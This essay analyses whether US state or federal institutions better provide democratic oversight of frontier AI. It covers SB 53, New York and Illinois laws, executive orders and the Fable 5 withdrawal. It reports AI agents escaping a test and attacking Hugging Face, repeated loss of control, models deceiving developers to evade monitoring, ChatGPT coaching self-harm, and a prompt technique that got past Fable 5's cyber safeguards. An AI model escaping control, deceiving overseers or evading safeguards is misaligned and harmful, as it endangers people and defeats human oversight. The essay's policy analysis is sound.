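# Do state or federal institutions better support democratic oversight of frontier AI development?

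## What would make oversight of frontier AI democratic?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can write software, work on scientific problems or hold a conversation. In the United States, state governments and the federal government both claim the job of overseeing the companies that build them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Congress has passed no comparable statute, so the president and the agencies that answer to him carry out most federal oversight.

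Democratic oversight means supervision by institutions that citizens can watch, question, and replace or redirect through elections, legislatures and courts. An efficient regulator may or may not provide it. Most of the argument over whether states or the federal government should oversee frontier AI concerns innovation, cost and national security, which are separate from whether citizens get a say.

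### What there is to oversee

Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a very large computer processes an enormous collection of text, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

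In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki points out that developers can measure how well a model predicts text, but they did not know beforehand which abilities would come with a given score. Fluent conversation appeared at one level of accuracy, and transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared much later, at a higher level. Overseers can therefore learn rather little from the plans for a frontier model, and somebody has to test the finished model.

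Developing a cutting-edge AI model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The research organization Epoch AI lists the best-resourced frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta.

Laws need a more precise threshold than "most capable". California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets it at 10^26 computing operations. The count includes pretraining and any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) had defended this kind of measure as the best then available, because computing power correlates with both capability and risk.

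SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations has quickly become outdated. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that set new performance marks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which draws on Kaplan's figures. So a model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without meeting the law's definition. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has conceded that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and the company has proposed 10^25 instead since June 2026, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must vote to change the number.

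An overseer might want to look at several stages of a model's development and use. The earliest is training, where an overseer could check what the developer is building and whether thieves could copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. The next is internal use. A company's staff can run a model before any outsider sees it, increasingly to help build the next model, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens at this stage. Public release is the most familiar point of control, and the one where outside testers can most easily check a developer's claims. After release, an overseer might want to look at incidents, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control and causes harm.

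Government use is a different case because the government is both overseer and customer. Citizens may need protection from what an agency does with a model as well as from a company's mistakes. State law does little to protect them from federal agencies, since SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Who governs what in the United States

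Congress writes federal statutes. The president signs or vetoes them and directs most of the agencies that apply them. The president can also use executive orders to instruct those agencies, but not to create powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

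Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, governor and agencies. In most states, voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, separately from the governor, whereas the president can dismiss the federal attorney general. In California, the elected attorney general enforces SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, while developers send their incident reports to an emergency office under the governor, who cannot dismiss the attorney general.

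Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, suggests as a rule of thumb that states have the stronger case for regulating local matters that involve their "police power", the duty to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. The federal government has the stronger case on interstate commerce and national security. Bullock concludes that in an ideal world federal bodies would do most of the regulating of frontier development. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reach a similar view on economic grounds. They argue that because a model is expensive to develop but cheap to serve to each additional customer, the market is national and benefits from uniform rules. These are good arguments about competence and cost, but they don't settle whether voters could see a national regulator's work.

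When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails as long as Congress acted within its powers. This is called preemption. Congress can state it explicitly in a statute, and courts can also infer it where federal rules are so thorough that they cover a whole field.

How much power federal preemption takes from states depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and one state required a report within three. If the federal rule were a floor, the state could keep its three-day deadline, and federal law would override only weaker state rules, such as a 30-day deadline. If it were a ceiling, federal law would override the three-day deadline too, and no state could require reports sooner than 15 days. Federal law on medical devices imposes a ceiling by barring states from setting requirements that differ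 from the federal ones.

The openness and accountability of the federal arrangement matter more if the federal rule is a ceiling than if it is a floor. Voters who find a floor too weak can still seek a stricter rule from their state legislature, but a ceiling leaves them only the federal arrangement.

### Six tests

The word "democratic" is too vague for comparing a California statute with a White House agreement, so this section breaks it into six questions. They are a working standard, not constitutional doctrine, and people who care most about speed in an emergency will weigh them differently from people who care most about preventing abuse of power.

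- **Authorization:** did elected lawmakers grant the power?
- **Visibility:** can the public and legislators learn what the overseer found?
- **Contestability:** can anyone challenge a decision in court, or voters at an election?
- **Independence:** is the overseer free of the companies it oversees, and of one person's will?
- **Capacity:** can the overseer understand the technology and act on what it learns?
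- **Reach:** does the overseer answer to all those affected, and cover all the relevant actors?

Authorization is clear when a legislature has voted on AI specifically, but less so when officials apply an old statute to a new purpose. Congress did grant the power, but the members who voted for it may never have imagined a language model, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the power used this way.

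Oversight can be visible to legislators, to voters, or to both. Legislators who receive a confidential briefing can at least ask follow-up questions and change the law, but if voters are told nothing, they cannot judge the overseer or the legislators.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress shows what contestability can look like. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The court requirement protects developers from arbitrary officials, but it does less for citizens who think the department should have acted and did not. American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, so elections are usually the better remedy for those citizens.

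An overseer needs independence from both the companies it oversees and the elected executive, and it can have one without the other. The familiar danger is capture, in which an overseer's decisions shift toward the interests of those it oversees. But an agency that no company can sway may still do whatever a president or governor tells it to. Separately elected attorneys general offer some protection against executive control but no particular protection against capture.

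The federal government starts with an advantage in capacity because it has more national security expertise, which Fu and Phillips-Robins count among the main historical reasons for federal control of a technology. The problem with the 10^26 compute threshold is also one of capacity, because an overseer that cannot tell which models are at the frontier will spend its effort on the wrong ones.

A state's AI rules can affect people who cannot vote there. Californians make up about one in nine Americans, and only they can vote out California's officials. Yet *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that the choices those officials make in implementing SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad. An Ohio resident may well benefit from California's rules but has no say in them. Federal officials answer, at least in principle, to the whole national electorate, and they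 can deal with developers in every state.

No institution is likely to pass all six tests, partly because they conflict. The clearest case is that of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, which got deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gives METR's top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Without that right METR would presumably have seen less, so readers got a better-informed judgment but very little means of checking it.

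Public overseers face the same trade-off. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from California's public records law, and the federal Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 security order) set up classified benchmarks for frontier models. There is a decent case for both kinds of secrecy. Companies report more candidly in confidence, and a published test soon loses its value because developers can train on the answers. But citizens must then trust the overseer's account of what it found.

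Some of that loss is avoidable. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not, so readers know where the gaps are. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can still seek it.

### Legislation or executive discretion

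Choosing between state and federal oversight is different from choosing between power that a legislature has defined in a statute and power that a president, governor or agency exercises at its own discretion. The two choices are easy to confuse in 2026 because they happen to coincide. California's best-known oversight measure is a statute, which Brookings describes as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into public accountability, while federal measures are mostly orders and agreements.

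The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) shows what discretion can deliver. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, officials and the companies set dates for these measures. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company has until the end of 2026 to set up an in-house team and bring in an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027.

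The accord calls for outside audits, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not oblige them to hire one. The accord also needed no vote in a divided Congress, and officials can revise it as the technology changes, while the legislature must act to change California's 10^26 threshold. These are serious advantages in a fast-moving field. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The company also picks its own auditor, and nothing in the announced terms gives citizens or legislators a right to see what the auditor finds.

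Discretion is also fragile. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, calls President Biden's AI policy a decent start but "written in sand". She adds that executive action used up political effort that could have gone into a statute, and gave Congress an excuse to do nothing. That argument is harder to prove, since the gridlock that pushed Biden toward executive action might have blocked a bill anyway.

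An executive can also pursue a policy that legislators have declined to adopt. Bullock recounts how the Senate voted 99–1 in the summer of 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge and deter such laws. The order is weaker than the moratorium would have been, but the president could issue it without a vote in Congress.

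State executives also have discretion. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill more demanding than SB 53, after both houses of the legislature had passed it. SB 53 lets the governor's emergency office accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Federal oversight, for its part, can rest on statute rather than executive discretion. Anthropic's draft is one of several competing bills before Congress. A federal statute like it would explicitly authorize the government's powers, make any attempt to block a model subject to a judge's review, and apply nationwide, but it would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Comparing SB 53 with the White House accord therefore means comparing a statute with a voluntary agreement, and much of the difference between them would remain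 if California had negotiated the accord and Congress had passed the statute.

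## What can state institutions do today?

Three states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one in force as of December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws require companies to explain publicly how they manage the most severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but companies don't need a state's permission to train or release a model.

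State attorneys general also have older powers over consumer protection and public nuisances, which apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on these powers when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about a model that could, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using a model internally. The company chooses what to commit to in its framework, but breaking those commitments violates the law. If it makes a material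 change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

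There is a serious argument for letting companies write their own rules. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, explains that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Regulators who set detailed rules now might choose the wrong ones. The weakness of this approach is that a company can promise very little and easily keep its promises, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must reach.

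The incident rules depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

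- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

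The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a police department, in which case the developer still has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services. The public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

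Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default is every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule. These summaries give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company has used. However, the company does both the assessing and the summarizing, and SB 53 gives the office no right to test the models.

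Employees are a possible check on those accounts. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An employee can sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

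The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the concessions in the bill. The concessions cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made risk assessments for internal models confidential instead of public.

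### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act close to SB 53. However, New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Large developers must report them within 72 hours of discovery, according to Government Technology.

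New York also creates a dedicated oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will issue yearly reports and can make rules to implement the act. Rulemaking is a considerable advantage because the field changes quickly. If developers start filing vague reports, for instance, the office may be able to specify what a report must contain without waiting for a new statute.

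But the change moved some power away from the state attorney general, who is elected. The original bill would have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that in the final version, the new office receives developers' safety reports instead. That office answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. The attorney general can still sue developers.

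Illinois's law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a significant step beyond California and New York. The state senate passed the bill 52–5 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. But a compliance audit is narrower than a safety test. An auditor could find that a company followed every procedure it had promised and still not know whether its newest model was dangerous.

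Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement and the rules on safety frameworks take effect in January 2028. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, as in New York, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), which describes the bill that the legislature passed.

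### California's rules for auditors

Requiring audits does little good without competent, independent auditors. Newsom signed two bills to address this in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. SB 813 adds a more selective status, the independent verification organization, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

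The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for that status and the procedures for revoking it. An organization may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company.

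SB 813 does not require any company to hire one of these organizations. It does offer one legal incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof that the company behaved well. California will therefore have a system for approving auditors without requiring companies to use them, while Illinois will require companies to use an auditor. Illinois could benefit from California's vetting, since a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois may well choose one that California has approved.

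### One incident in three states

Suppose that on March 6, 2028, with all three laws fully in force, a large developer in San Francisco discovers it has lost control of an unreleased model. During an internal test, the model reached the internet and broke into a Chicago hospital's computers. Equipment failed and a patient was injured. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53 because the loss of control caused bodily injury. The other two laws follow SB 53's definitions closely, so the company would presumably have to report the incident in all three states.

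If other patients are still in danger, SB 53 requires the company to warn an appropriate authority, perhaps the Chicago police, by Tuesday. The company files its ordinary reports afterward.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State authorities |
| Deadline | March 21 | March 9 | March 9 |
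| Who can take the company to court | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| What follows | Yearly summary without company names | Yearly report by the office | Yearly outside audit of the company's compliance |

California, where the company has its headquarters, can be the last state to get a report, 12 days after New York and Illinois. Its Office of Emergency Services must then review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

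The injury alone doesn't make the company liable to a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general would need to show that the company reported late, misled the public or broke its own framework. The attorney general would have a strong case if the company had promised to run such tests on computers with no internet connection, but a much harder one if it had promised only to take "appropriate precautions". The patient could sue the company under ordinary injury law, but not for violating SB 53.

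Residents of all three states could read the company's published safety commitments and compare them with whatever the hospital or the press revealed. They couldn't obtain the California incident report through a records request. They might first hear officially from California in the next annual summary to the legislature and governor, which must omit identifying details. Because there are so few frontier companies, some readers might guess which one was involved, but they would have little way to judge whether it had been careless.

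Suppose instead that the model had broken into the same hospital, copied its files and caused $20 million in damage, but hurt nobody. The company probably wouldn't have to report it to California. With no injuries and damage far below $1 billion, the incident could only qualify under the category for deceptive models. The company would be the first to judge whether its model had used deception, and whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

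### What California has enforced so far

Something like that second case has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials concluded that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law also didn't cover several later incidents involving other developers. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state had designed SB 53 so it could be updated as threats changed.

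SB 53's high reporting threshold excludes much of the evidence the law most needs to collect. Singer and colleagues describe the law's main purpose as generating evidence about AI risks before deciding on stronger rules. A break-out that hurts nobody is valuable for that purpose because it shows which safeguards fail while the consequences are still minor. A high threshold does have some justification, since it spares the state many trivial reports, and companies are more likely to take a reporting duty seriously if it is rare and reserved for serious incidents.

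The attorney general could also investigate and sue. In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its tests and of creating a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It is the first state suit over the cyberattacks, though other attorneys general are also investigating.

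The choice of law affects what a court can do. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes and asks for court orders as well as money. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. That would be a much stronger intervention than a fine, but it would come only after a lawsuit that could take years.

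The lawsuit has also given the public information that it had not received from SB 53's confidential reports. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI has not yet answered these claims in court. In September it published its own framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean toward disclosure even when unsure how significant an incident was.

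State attorneys general have also acted on other harms. Reuters reports that a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Most state attorneys general have no frontier AI statute to enforce, but they can act under general consumer law, at least after harm has occurred.

### The November 2026 proposals

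Newsom responded to the break-outs with an executive order on September 18. It gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on safety frameworks, a shutdown mechanism and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of these ideas had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order could speed up work on the new auditor laws, but the larger changes need a vote of the legislature.

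He released the recommendations on November 18. The Government Operations Agency had prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. They are proposals, and California has none of these powers today:

- The state would set baseline safety, security and transparency standards, instead of leaving each company to write its own.
- Licensed independent organizations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
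- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- State officials could order an immediate emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The proposed auditors would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state now relies mostly on developers' own accounts, so these findings might do more for oversight than the shutdown power, which officials would rarely use.

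The proposals also address who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs because they want more work from them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggests the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Companies would still pay for the audits, but auditors would no longer have to please them to get the next contract.

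According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, to use the shutdown power. Their order would take effect at once, while the developer challenged it in court. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

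Unlike California's approach, Anthropic's draft federal bill would require federal officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model. This gives better protection against officials who are mistaken or politically motivated, but acting before going to court makes more sense when a model is already doing damage. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and a future one could be over sooner. California's approach seems reasonable for an emergency, as long as the courts can review an order within days, but it would be a poor way to settle an ordinary disagreement about whether a model was safe enough to release.

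The limits on recursive self-improvement would be harder to write. AI already does much of the coding at frontier companies, and no obvious line separates a useful programming assistant from a model that designs its successor. The panel also recommends making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state data before it tried to set a cap.

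Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

### How the states do on the six tests

States do best on authorization. Elected legislators debated and voted on rules specifically for frontier AI, sometimes by wide margins, as in the California Senate's final 37–0 vote on SB 813. The lawsuit against OpenAI has a weaker claim to authorization because it applies general statutes to events that the legislators who passed them could hardly have foreseen. A judge will decide whether the statutes cover those events.

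Visibility is much more uneven. Anyone can read what a company promises, but the state keeps incident reports confidential. Legislators are guaranteed only a yearly summary. SB 53 allows officials to share the incident reports with them but doesn't require it, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security heavily before doing so. Lawmakers could fix much of this without exposing dangerous information, for example by requiring the office to publish the number and type of incidents at each company after a delay.

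SB 53 gives private individuals no general right to sue a developer they think has broken the law, and only whistleblowers can bring their own cases, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

The argument for letting only the attorney general enforce a new law is that private suits could multiply and different courts could interpret the law differently. But enforcement then depends on one official's priorities and budget. Voters can replace an attorney general who does nothing, though only at the next election, and only if they learn that there was something to act on.

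All three states elect their attorneys general separately from the governor, which is their main strength on independence. The offices that receive incident reports in California and New York are less independent because both are under the governor. An attorney general who never sees a report may not know there is a case to bring.

Both law and staffing limit state capacity. California can read what developers send, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand more during an investigation, but his complaint suggests that this can be slow when a company resists. Illinois's auditors should help from 2028, though they work for the companies they audit.

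The three laws reach the largest developers wherever their users live, but they leave out some actors citizens may care about, including federal agencies. They also restrict democracy at the local level. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can't set stricter ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state. The states give much the same reason for this as supporters of federal preemption give for overriding the states, which is that companies need one set of rules.

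## How does the federal government oversee frontier models without a statute?

Congress has passed no frontier AI safety law, yet federal officials have had more direct influence over the release of models than any state has. They rely on voluntary testing agreements with companies, executive orders, and older statutes that Congress wrote for other technologies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of those statutes, on exports, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. No state's frontier AI law gives officials the power to force such a withdrawal.

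### A testing office without a founding law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus toward AI's commercial potential, though it kept the job of evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

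Lutnick could do this by announcement because no statute establishes the office or defines its job. A future secretary could change its mission just as easily. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the work a legal basis by requiring the department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements provide for testing before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

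CAISI can't make a company hand over a model. It also has no authority to restrict one that does badly in its tests, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, sees this as an advantage. It argues that voluntary testing gives officials a few weeks to find and respond to threats without any new law, whereas a federal chokepoint would eventually become a political tool for whoever held office. That argument works best if testing stays separate from enforcement, and that separation became doubtful over the summer.

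### The June 2026 security order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House spent the following weeks arguing about how to respond. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government 90 days to review such models, but the order President Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

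Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and choose a threshold.
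2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting several other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

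The NSA, an intelligence agency, is in charge of judging commercial products, while NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies that the others must consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, since the criteria are secret, and that the public cannot comment on them, as it usually can on a federal standard.

The order's 30-day period for government access comes before a model's release to "trusted partners," although people often describe it as a review before public release. For example, a developer that plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on October 31 could give the government access from October 1. The order sets no date for public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) observes that the order also doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit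 how long early access can last, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

The order also has no procedure for a disagreement. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if officials and the developer can't agree on how to fix a problem. On paper, the developer can go ahead in either case.

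That follows from section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Trump probably had little choice, because, as Just Security argues, a compulsory system with no plausible basis in statute would soon have failed in court. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly under the framework can't sue on the basis of the order.

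The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026), but the administration had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first big test of federal power came before the framework existed. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

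Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the government.

On Friday, June 12, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It arrived at 5:21pm, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

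Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick gave no specific details. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

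Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5*, which Anthropic (2026) published when the controls ended, reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit code, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that's right, cutting off Fable 5 denied foreign spies very little. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government didn't publish any technical evidence for its position.

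Officials, by contrast, complain that Anthropic was slow to take the problem seriously. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council. A few hours seems a short time to judge a dispute over technical evidence, though waiting longer would have been risky if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared.

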